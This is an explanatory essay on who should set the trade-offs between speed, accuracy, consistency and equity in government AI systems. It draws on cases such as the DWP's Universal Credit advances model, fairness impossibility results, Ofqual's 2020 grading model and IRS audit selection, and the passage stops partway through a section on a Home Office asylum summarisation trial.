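# Who decides when an AI system's objectives conflict: decision authority in public-sector AI

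## What it means for an AI system to have objectives, and for someone to decide between them

Government bodies now commonly use AI systems to sort applications, answer enquiries, look for fraud and advise officials on individual cases. In the OECD's survey chapter *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government, and 27 reported using it in public services. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies, and two of them, Germany and the United States, did not take part.

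The public bodies that run AI systems want them to be fast, accurate, consistent and equitable, but past a certain point, more of one usually means giving up some of another. The balance may come from a law, a manager's decision, a supplier's standard product, or a number that a programmer typed in years ago and nobody has looked at since. The dispute over decision authority is about who should set that balance and who should answer for the result.

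### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Some contain errors because the claimant misstated her rent, forgot a part-time job or, occasionally, lied. A model, a program that has learned patterns from past claims, gives each new claim a risk score, which is its estimate of the chance that the claim contains an error. The office picks a threshold. Staff check every claim that scores above it by hand, and the office pays the rest at once. A false positive is a correct claim that the model flags, which delays the claimant's payment unnecessarily. A false negative is a claim with an error that the office pays without checking because the model didn't flag it.

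The office is invented, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something similar. It runs a model on requests for advances, which support people until their first Universal Credit payment arrives. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024/25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the model gives each request a risk score and flags those above a threshold. A member of staff then approves or declines each flagged request.

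### Objectives, written down or not

The EU's AI Act includes objectives in its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that work out how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain both terms. A developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for instance as a cost function, a formula whose value the training process tries to minimise. An observer can deduce an implicit objective from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and it may come from the training data without anyone having stated it.

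In the benefits office, the explicit objective might be to make as few wrong predictions as possible on last year's claims. If staff mostly checked self-employed people that year, the model may send self-employed people for checks at a high rate. An outsider would reasonably conclude that checking them was one of the model's aims, though no one wrote it down.

The European Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends. The office's purpose is to promptly pay people what the rules entitle them to. A model can do very well on its cost function while the office pays people late or pays them the wrong amount. So when officials argue about conflicting objectives, they usually mean the results that the model, staff and rules are together meant to achieve, which are broader than the cost function.

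For benefits decisions, the list of those results is fairly settled. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asks in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) whether decisions are fair, accurate, timely and consistent with others of the same type. A benefits office can measure each of these.

Speed is the number of days from claim to payment. It is usually summarised by the median, the wait that half of claimants fall below and half exceed. DWP reports that advances the model flags and a human then approves arrive a median of one day later than those that go through automatically. The median doesn't show the longest waits, so it would not reveal that someone had waited three weeks.

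Accuracy is the share of claims that the office decides correctly. The office learns the truth only about claims that somebody checks, so to measure accuracy it also needs to check a random sample of unflagged claims. DWP sends staff a control group along with the flagged requests, and says the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. Most flagged requests could still be honest. If random checks found fraud in 2 out of 100 requests (an invented figure), a model three times as effective would find it in 6 of every 100 it flagged and delay 94 people who had done nothing wrong.

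Consistency means that the same claim gets the same treatment no matter which caseworker handles it or when it arrives. The office can test this by having several caseworkers assess the same file independently, or by running last year's claims through this year's model and counting how many decisions change.

Equity concerns how wrongful checks fall on different groups. One natural measure is the share of correct claims in each group that staff nevertheless check. If that share is 5 per cent for claimants under 25 and 2 per cent for everyone else, young people with correct claims are delayed more often. There are other measures, so anyone who calls a system equitable has to say which one they mean. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published that July, uses two others: how often the model flags each group's requests, and how often staff confirm a flagged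 request as fraudulent. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected the flagged requests of both groups at equivalent rates. DWP treated the mismatch as a reason to retrain the model, though another analyst might have considered the equivalent rejection rates fair.

The department nevertheless judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running, with minimal concern about discrimination. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch interprets internal analyses of the same model as showing consistent, statistically significant bias. The disagreement is partly factual, because age was the only legally protected characteristic for which DWP had enough data. But it is also about how much unevenness to accept for a given amount of fraud prevention, and better data would not settle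 that.

### Eight places where someone can fix the balance

A weight is how much one objective counts against another. In some systems, weights are numbers in a formula. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), advice that grew out of a US commission on national security, points out that values also enter through engineering choices that don't look like weights. In the benefits office there are at least eight such choices: the target, the training data, the error costs, the threshold, the staff capacity, the screen design, the override rule and the update.

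The target is the outcome that developers train the model to predict, as a stand-in for what the office cares about. If the target is "staff found any error", the model will flag many small paperwork mistakes. A target of "staff found a large overpayment" will direct checks towards people with large entitlements, who tend to be families with high rents. A target can also be easy to predict but wrong. In its discussion of model design, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts that American unemployment offices have allocated re-employment services by the predicted risk that a person would use up her benefits, and cites evidence that people at moderate risk gained most from the services.

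Training data carries old priorities into the model. If caseworkers used to check one district heavily, they found more errors there, and a model trained on their files will give that district higher scores. Somebody decides which years of files to include and whether to pay for random checks to correct the skew.

The risk score above which a claim should be checked depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let *m* be the harm from paying a claim that contains an error, and *c* the harm from checking a correct one. For a claim with risk score *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *m* from paying without a check and (1 − *p*) × *c* from checking, assuming that checks always catch the error. Checking is therefore better when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *m*). This threshold is 0.5 if the two harms are equal, and 0.2 if a missed error is four times as bad as a needless check.

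The calculation also works in reverse. An office that sets its threshold at 0.2 is acting as if a missed error were four times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there believes it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), which draws on medical decisions, finds that a threshold of 0.5 is well motivated when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified. It also reports that people who choose thresholds in practice have generally not based them on how bad each kind of mistake is.

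The number of staff also affects the threshold. If caseworkers can check 1,000 claims a month, the threshold will be whatever score leaves 1,000 claims above it. The person who set the staffing budget has in effect chosen how many errors go through, perhaps without knowing that there is a threshold.

The screen's design determines what a caseworker knows when she opens a flagged claim. It could show her the score, a red banner, a list of reasons, or nothing. DWP explains that its employees see no risk rating and aren't told that a model sent the request, and that a control group is included in the same queue to guard against human bias. Hiding this information protects claimants from officials who would simply trust the model, but it also prevents caseworkers from spending more time on claims with very high scores than on borderline ones.

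An override rule specifies when, and in which direction, staff may depart from the model's output. DWP's safeguard that a human always makes the decision applies only to requests that reach a human, and others go through automatically. An official can release a request that the model flagged, but no one reviews a doubtful request that scored low unless another control or the random sample catches it.

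The last stage is updating the model. DWP retrains its model after a significant fall in performance, or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. Someone has to choose which disparities warrant action. In its statistical annex, DWP treats a gap between groups as notable when one group's rate is less than 0.80 or more than 1.25 times that of the comparison group. Retraining also reduces consistency, even if the new model is better, because it may flag a claim in June that the old model would not have flagged in May.

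The system can run without anyone deliberately making any of these choices. Every working system has a default weighting, which is the balance between objectives that applies when no one has chosen one.

### Holding the authority and exercising it

Horvitz and colleagues say that such trade-offs require "someone or some organization to make a call about the trade". Decision authority is the recognised power to make that call, together with the duty to answer for it. A programmer who picks the threshold has power over 10,000 claimants a month but lacks decision authority, because nobody has recognised that power or will ask her to explain how she used it.

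The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, figures chosen only for illustration, the subordinate decides 72 per cent of the time and the superior 20 per cent, even though the superior has formal authority over every decision.

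In the remaining 8 per cent neither of them knows anything, and in the model nothing happens. In the benefits office, however, claims keep arriving and the software still processes them, using the default setting when neither level knows anything.

In the model, a superior has less control when she has too much to oversee or too little time before the decision is due, both familiar problems in large agencies. Aghion and Tirole don't treat this simply as a fault, since a subordinate whose proposals usually go through has more reason to work on them. How reassuring that is depends on whether the two want roughly the same thing. A supplier whose fee rises with each fraud detected may not want the same thing as a director who is worried about waiting times.

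In public administration, actual power has shifted over the decades, often with little change in job titles. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift through the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once settled each grant by personal judgement. They awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s the agency automated one step after another with computers, and it had to standardise each step first. This removed the officials' whims and most of their discretion. System analysts and software designers became the key actors, and Bovens and Zouridis ask how a constitutional state is to control the discretion that analysts and designers now hold.

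### What is different about a public body

A private firm also has to trade speed against accuracy, but it can measure both against profit. Public organisations have several broad goals and "no single, clear answer" about which comes first, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for American transport agencies. It advises leaders to state explicitly how they will rank these goals.

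Public bodies also have stricter legal duties. Bovens and Zouridis describe a continental European tradition in which an agency's action must rest on a law, the law must supply a standard for the content of the action, and the agency must apply that standard. The agency must also prepare decisions carefully, justify them, keep them proportionate and treat equal cases equally, and a citizen who thinks it has failed can generally go to court. British public bodies have a statutory duty to pay due regard to equality, which DWP cites in defence of its model. These duties are hard to meet with a threshold, because telling a citizen that their claim scored 0.23 and the line was at 0.20 is accurate but hardly justifies the decision.

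Claimants also can't switch to another benefits office. Someone whose bank is slow can open an account elsewhere, and a bank that loses enough customers will notice. An agency that chooses a bad balance between objectives doesn't lose claimants this way, so it finds out through appeals, complaints, journalists and elections, if at all. The formal channels are often limited. The OECD found that 14 of 36 countries require a risk assessment before a government AI system goes into use, and that 8 have ways for citizens to give feedback or complain.

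Someone should hold the authority, and there are four main candidates. The first is the frontline official, the caseworker who handles the claim and can see what the model left out. The second is an accountable official, a named senior person who approves the system and answers for its effects. The third is the legislature, together with agencies that use rulemaking, the formal process for adopting binding rules with public notice, comments, stated reasons and court review. The fourth is the people affected, who would set the weights themselves because they live with the errors.

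## Why speed, accuracy, consistency and equity conflict

Who holds the authority would matter much less if a good enough system could deliver all four objectives at once. Sometimes an office can improve them together. For example, fixing slow software and a confusing claim form can make it both faster and more accurate. Some trade-offs are also small in practice. Once the easy improvements run out, though, the office is on the trade-off frontier, the set of options in which it can't improve one objective without worsening another.

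Speed, accuracy, consistency and equity can conflict for four unrelated reasons. Two reasonable measures of equity may be mathematically incompatible. There may not be enough money or staff to serve everyone. Better decisions may take longer than claimants can wait. And a rule that treats everyone alike will be wrong for some individuals. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. For example, a bigger budget shortens a queue but doesn't make incompatible measures of equity compatible.

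### Two groups with different error rates

Suppose that half of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claims come from people with irregular earnings and half from people with steady wages. Irregular earnings are hard to report, so 40 per cent of the first group's claims contain an error, compared with 20 per cent of the second's. The model appears to treat the groups identically, because in each group it catches 70 per cent of the errors and 60 per cent of the claims it flags contain an error.

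Irregular earners with correct claims are more than two and a half times as likely to be checked as steady earners with correct claims. Irregular earners submit 2,000 claims with errors, and the model catches 1,400 of them. Those make up 60 per cent of the group's flags, so the model flags about 2,333 claims in all, including 933 correct ones. Staff therefore needlessly check 31 per cent of the group's 3,000 correct claims. Among steady earners, the model catches 700 of 1,000 errors and flags 467 of 4,000 correct claims, or 12 per cent. Staff carry out 3,500 checks across both groups.

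Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind these figures:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group's claims that contain an error. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that contain an error. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of claims with errors that the model misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it flags. For irregular earners the FPR is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or 0.31. For steady earners it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or 0.12. Only the first fraction, which comes from the base rate, differs. However good the programmers are, two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different base rates must have different false positive rates.

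Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal positive predictive value (PPV), meaning a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for either race. The data, on 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida, supported both claims. Because recorded reoffending was 51 per cent among black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants, no version of the tool could have had both equal PPV and equal error rates for the two groups.

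The problem arises even before anyone sets a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets out three conditions for a fair risk score. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the claims that score 0.3 contain errors, whichever group they come from. The average score for correct claims should be the same in both groups, as should the average score for claims with errors. The paper proves that a system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

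In the benefits office example, let *x* be the average score of correct claims in each group and *y* the average score of claims with errors. If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of claims with errors in it. For irregular earners that means 3,000*x* + 2,000*y* = 2,000, and for steady earners 4,000*x* + 1,000*y* = 1,000. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which requires a model that never makes a mistake. Even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result holds wherever the scores come from, so it would also apply to a panel of experienced caseworkers.

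The office therefore has to give up one kind of equality. If it wants irregular earners with correct claims to face the same 12 per cent rate of needless checks as everyone else, and still wants 60 per cent of flags to be right, the identity limits it to catching 26 per cent of that group's errors, or 525 instead of 1,400. Alternatively, it could keep catching 70 per cent of errors in both groups and aim for needless checks on 20 per cent of correct claims in each. The total numbers of errors caught and needless checks wouldn't change, but 70 per cent of flags would be right for irregular earners and 47 per cent for steady ones. The office would need a model that sorts irregular earners' claims better than the present one does, and it would check 333 more correct claims from steady earners only to make the rates of needless checks equal.

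All this assumes the base rates are accurate, but part of the difference between 40 and 20 per cent may only reflect whom staff have checked most in the past.

### Too little to go round

Besides imposing burdens like checks, public bodies hand out things that people want, such as shelter beds or extra help at school. They often use an algorithm to decide who comes first. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In both, policymakers sort people into categories, for instance by level of need. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before it moves to the next, and stops when the budget runs out. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed slice of the budget.

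Suppose the agency has *B* places to give out, a category contains *n* people, and the categories above it contain *A* people. Under strict ranking, each member's chance of a place, *P*, is:

- 1, if *A* + *n* is no more than *B*
- (*B* − *A*) / *n*, if the places run out partway through the category
- 0, if *A* is at least *B*

Under weighted shares, *P* is the smaller of 1 and (*w* × *B*) / (*n* × *W*), where *w* is the category's weight and *W* is the sum of all weights. If a category has more places than people, the extra places go unused.

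Suppose 1,000 people a month ask the benefits office for an appointment with a caseworker who can help them complete a claim. The office treats 200 of them as urgent because they have run out of money. City and rural residents each account for 500 requests, but 160 of the urgent ones come from the city. Everyone in the same urgency category has the same chance of an appointment, so the office isn't discriminating against anyone. The first four columns of results below are based on strict ranking, and the last is based on reserving half of the appointments for each category.

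| Appointments | City residents served | Rural residents served | Gap | Ratio | Ratio under weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 66% | 54% | 12 points | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 32% | 8% | 24 points | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4.0 | 1.6 |

As the budget falls from 600 appointments to 200, the city's advantage under strict ranking grows from a ratio of 1.2 to 4. Further cuts don't change the ratio, because everyone who gets an appointment now comes from the urgent list, and only the makeup of that list affects the ratio. But those cuts do shrink the gap from 24 percentage points to 6. A manager who tracked only the gap would think the scheme was getting fairer, even though it was no longer helping most people.

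Moon and Guha similarly suggest that a policymaker may find a small gap acceptable, whereas a person waiting for housing may feel the ratio between somebody else's chance and her own. That is plausible, though they rely on earlier ethnographic work and did not ask anyone waiting for housing. They also warn that, under strict ranking, relative disparities can become arbitrarily large as resources run short. This can happen only if a group is almost absent from the top category. The ratio is then also very sensitive to small changes: if one group's rate is 40 per cent and another's is 1 per cent, adding one percentage point to each cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20.

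The effect is modest in the paper's illustration, which uses shelter data from a large North American city and assumes that families have priority over single adults for permanent housing. With housing for 5 per cent of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of everyone else, a 26 per cent better chance for refugees by the paper's calculation. Weighted shares, with 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, cut that advantage to 13 per cent. The model covers a single round of allocation and leaves out lotteries, queues and the discretion of staff, any of which could widen or narrow the difference.

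Weighted shares also have a drawback. With 100 appointments, strict ranking helps 100 of the 200 people who have no money, while weighted shares help 50 of them and give the other 50 appointments to people who could have waited. Either policy could be called equitable. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, reviewed 202 research papers and found that only 27 per cent defined equity, variously by need, contribution or equal treatment.

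### Deciding before all the facts are in

More staff would ease the appointment problem, but even a well-staffed office has to stop gathering evidence at some point and decide. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, examine this conflict in driverless cars. A car's sensors can disagree, as when one camera has a pedestrian in view and another does not yet, and reconciling them takes time while the car is moving. Cooper and Levy use "accuracy" to mean agreement among the parts of a machine about the state of the world, which engineers call consistency. In an office, accuracy means the share of claims decided correctly and consistency means treating like claims alike, but the trade-off with speed is similar.

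Designers can choose any point along the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A cash machine is slow because the bank confirms the balance across its network before the machine pays out. A social media site shows comments immediately, sometimes in the wrong order, because such mistakes hardly matter. For a car, the best point changes with the surroundings, so Cooper and Levy compare the choice to a movable dial. A car that detects something far ahead on an empty country road can take longer to work out what it is, but on a busy street an extra half-second spent making sure could kill someone.

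In 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after failing for more than six seconds to resolve conflicting sensor readings. There was no other traffic, and Cooper and Levy think the car could probably have slowed down safely while it identified what was ahead. One of several causes of the crash was that the car had no adequate way of handling uncertainty.

Governments have long had to balance speed against accuracy. Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2020), in *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, point out that law and public health already have policies for doing so. Courts want the full facts, but they also impose filing deadlines and limitation periods. The US Food and Drug Administration requires trials before a drug goes on sale, whereas the US road safety regulator lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies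 mainly on recalls. A benefits office can likewise check a claim before it pays, or pay at once and recover any overpayment later. Paying at once lets the claimant pay the rent on time, but it may leave them with a debt.

Suppose a hiring freeze halves the office's capacity, from 3,500 checks a month to 1,750. If the office doesn't change the threshold, the queue grows by 1,750 flagged claims a month. After three months, 5,250 people are waiting, 2,100 of them with correct claims. A newly flagged claim will then take three months to reach a caseworker.

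The office could instead raise the threshold until only 1,750 claims score above it. Nobody waits longer, but more errors get through. The highest-scoring claims are the most likely to contain errors, so this example assumes that 80 per cent of flags are now right. Staff then find 1,400 errors a month instead of 2,100, and miss 1,600 instead of 900. If a full check always finds the error, the share of claims the office decides correctly falls from 91 to 84 per cent. Needless checks also fall, from 1,400 to 350, but irregular earners may well bear a larger share of those that remain.

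Caseworkers could instead spend half as long on each file. If a hurried check finds two-thirds of the errors, the office again catches 1,400 errors and decides 84 per cent of claims correctly, but 1,400 people with correct claims still go through a check. On these figures, hurrying is worse than raising the threshold. It is also the hardest response for outsiders to notice, because the number of checks and the waiting times stay the same.

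### One rule for every school

Consistency lets people compare results across places and years. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, prioritized consistency in a system that graded hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

In March, the education secretary had cancelled that summer's exams because of covid. Ofqual had initially advised trying to hold them with social distancing, according to HuffPost's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. Universities still needed A-level grades, the usual basis for admission at 18, and the government wanted the spread of grades to resemble that of other years.

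Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers submitted two things for every pupil in every subject: the grade the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's place in a rank order. The regulator trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people judge relative standing better than absolute standing. The grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*, the top A-level grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally considered how their pupils would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting the grades unchanged would have favoured pupils with optimistic teachers.

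The model therefore predicted a distribution of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for any difference in earlier attainment between this year's pupils and their predecessors. Pupils then received these grades in the order their teachers had ranked them. If the model predicts two As for a school with 20 chemistry pupils, the top two pupils get them. If five pupils would have earned an A in the exam, the other three get a B or lower. Their teacher can move them up the ranking but can't add a third A.

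The model held the national standard constant and kept each school's place within it roughly the same. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) promised that the results would carry the "same currency" as those of other years. In Ofqual's consultation, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the model's aims. After the consultation, Ofqual (2020) decided that the model would not try to reflect a school's trend of improvement, because of the risk of unfairness.

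The method disadvantaged strong pupils at schools with weak records, and pupils at schools that were improving. In an email published by Schools Week (2021), a critic had warned that students would be judged on their schools' prior attainment rather than on individual merit. Pupils in very small classes largely avoided this problem. No statistical model can reliably predict grades for a handful of pupils, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades in those classes. A rule meant to treat everyone alike therefore treated pupils differently according to the size of their class.

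In tests on 2019 data, more than 90 per cent of the model's predictions were accurate to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But a university place can depend on one grade. HuffPost reported that the model had downgraded 40 per cent of A-level results and that poorer teenagers were disproportionately affected.

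*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2021) reports that the regulators' own analyses found that attainment gaps between groups of pupils had not widened. Both accounts may be right, since downgrading is measured against the grades teachers had submitted, while a widening gap is measured against earlier years. A model built on schools' past results can reproduce an old inequality without adding to it. Whether that is equitable depends on whether the old results were an acceptable starting point, and there was little public discussion of this before results day.

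The government withdrew the calculated grades four days after A-level results came out, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that each pupil received the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's grade. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* attributes the withdrawal to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation puts more weight on the public's lack of confidence in the models used in all four UK nations. Regulators had done little to review individual results before releasing them and had expected appeals to correct the mistakes.

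Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that delivering results comparable to exams had been "an impossible task" and that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*. He had an interest in saying so, but the way grades were set supports his claim. Better predictions would have given fewer pupils the wrong grade. Still, any realistic model that fixed the number of each grade in advance would have given some pupils lower grades than they would have earned, and those pupils would have had no exam paper to explain the result.

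Going back to teachers' grades shifted the disadvantage to other people. Ofqual estimated that nearly twice as many grades would be A*s, so someone who had sat the exams in 2019 and applied to university a year later was competing with pupils whose teachers had graded them on how they might perform on a good day.

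## How default settings decide the conflict without anyone choosing

Ofqual at least made its choice in public. It consulted on the model's aims beforehand, and people who disliked the results knew whom to blame. Many public bodies never hold a consultation because nobody there realises there is a choice to make. A programmer keeps the software's default setting, or a team judges a new tool by whatever is easiest to count. The system still has to trade one objective against another to run.

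### Thresholds that nobody worked out

The benefits office should check a claim when its risk score is above *c* / (*c* + *m*), where *c* is the harm from a needless check and *m* the harm from a missed error. Rearranging this formula shows what weights an office with threshold *t* is acting on:

*m* / *c* = (1 − *t*) / *t*

At 0.5 the two harms count equally, and at 0.05 a missed error counts 19 times as much as a needless check.

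Much classification software uses a threshold of 0.5 unless somebody changes it. This default can conflict with an office's own priorities, even though it looks neutral because it flags claims that are more likely than not to contain an error. Suppose the office's managers would say, if asked, that a missed error is four times as bad as a needless check. By their standards, paying a claim that scores 0.4 has an expected harm of 1.6, compared with 0.6 for checking it, but the software lets the claim through because its score is below 0.5.

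The right threshold also depends on the share of errors that checks find. If that share is *d*, the threshold becomes *c* / (*c* + *d* × *m*). If hurried checks find two-thirds of errors, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.27, so a manager who tells staff to hurry should also send them fewer claims.

When staff are scarce, the threshold also depends on the staff time each check uses. If that time is worth *k*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*) / (*c* + *m*). Suppose *c* is 1, *m* is 4, and a hiring freeze raises the threshold to 0.6. The office is then acting as if the staff time for one check were worth 2, twice the harm of a needless check. An outsider who left out *k* would conclude that the office considers a needless check 1.5 times as bad as a missed error. Both interpretations fit the threshold, and whoever froze the hiring probably considered neither.

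The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, can audit far fewer people than its models would flag. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) therefore simulates the IRS's choices by ranking taxpayers and selecting the top 0.644 per cent, the average share audited from 2010 to 2014. The threshold is whatever score the last person selected has.

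Budget cuts reduced the IRS's overall audit rate from 1 per cent in 2010 to 0.5 per cent in 2016. For people earning between $1 million and $5 million, it fell from about 8 per cent to 2.2 per cent. The IRS uses in-person audits more for high earners, and it lost a larger share of the examiners who conduct them than of those who work by mail. Scrutiny of rich people therefore fell without anyone having to decide that they deserved less of it. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the previous year.

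### What the model predicts

Changing a system's target can change who gets checked, even if the number of checks stays the same. Black and colleagues tested this with about 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Random selection matters because ordinary audit files cover only people the IRS already suspected.

They trained some models to predict whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and others to predict the amount. The table gives their annual estimates for three models that each select the same number of people. Linear discriminant analysis is an older statistical method that approximates what the IRS has historically used, and a random forest is a more flexible method that combines many decision trees.

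| Model | Predicts | Underpaid tax found | Audits that find no substantial error | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicts whether someone has misreported looks excellent if the agency only cares about how often its audits find misreporting. More than 96 per cent of them do. But the model mostly selects people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the highest-earning fifth, because misreporting is easier to predict further down the income scale.

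A model that predicts the amount finds more than three times as much money and shifts audits towards high earners. With 1.125 million audits a year, it would also audit about 262,000 people who have done nothing substantially wrong, up from about 39,000. An official could reasonably prefer the first target to save honest taxpayers' time, or prefer the amount to raise more revenue or scrutinise the rich. A data scientist who picks whichever target is easier to train makes this choice without considering any of those reasons.

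Black and colleagues also tried keeping the original target and forcing the random forest to catch misreporters at equal rates across income groups. Its revenue fell from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and it still under-selected the highest earners.

The advantage of predicting amounts depends on the budget, though. When the researchers fixed spending at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, the random forest that predicted amounts found $2.2 billion and the one that predicted misreporting found $3.7 billion. Audits of high earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so the money runs out sooner. Selecting whoever offers the highest return per dollar solves the revenue problem but sends almost all the audits to people on low incomes.

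The choice of target also affects racial disparities in audits, even though the IRS does not record race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used names and neighbourhoods to estimate taxpayers' race on about 148 million returns, and checked their method against a smaller set of records with self-reported race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

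Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to people on low wages. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an academic study that attributed 78 per cent of the overall disparity to audits of EITC returns. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only part of the disparity, because there was also a large gap among claimants. Elzayn and colleagues simulated two ways of selecting the same number of claimants for audit.

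| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulation: predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulation: predicted underpayment of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The disparity reverses because the two targets detect different mistakes. Credits often depend on which children live with the claimant, and Black claimants more often make errors about dependants. One likely reason is that the rules stop an unmarried partner from claiming a child they help support. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

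Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns by total underpayment instead would raise the cost of the same number of audits nearly tenfold.

Elzayn and colleagues could not publish details of the confidential selection process, but simulating a focus on overclaimed credits gave them roughly the same racial disparity as the IRS's actual selection. The White House budget office had designated these credits as programmes at high risk of improper payments, so the decision to pursue overclaimed credits was deliberate. That decision brought a disparity that the IRS couldn't see in its own files.

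The agency has since accepted the general finding. In a letter to Congress, then-commissioner Werfel (2023) promised substantially fewer mail audits focused on refundable credits, and announced a change to how the risk scores use information about where children live and pilots of two alternative selection methods. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA, 2025), confirms that the IRS cut these audits that year but adds that the agency did not yet have results from its efforts. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall gap between Black taxpayers and others, but they will not by themselves narrow the gap among the claimants the IRS still audits, which depends on how it selects them.

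### What nobody measures

Officials deciding whether to adopt a tool usually compare results with and without it. If they measure time and cost but not equity, equity gets zero weight in the decision, even if every official involved cares about it.

The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that poses a similar problem. It uses a large language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of about 72.

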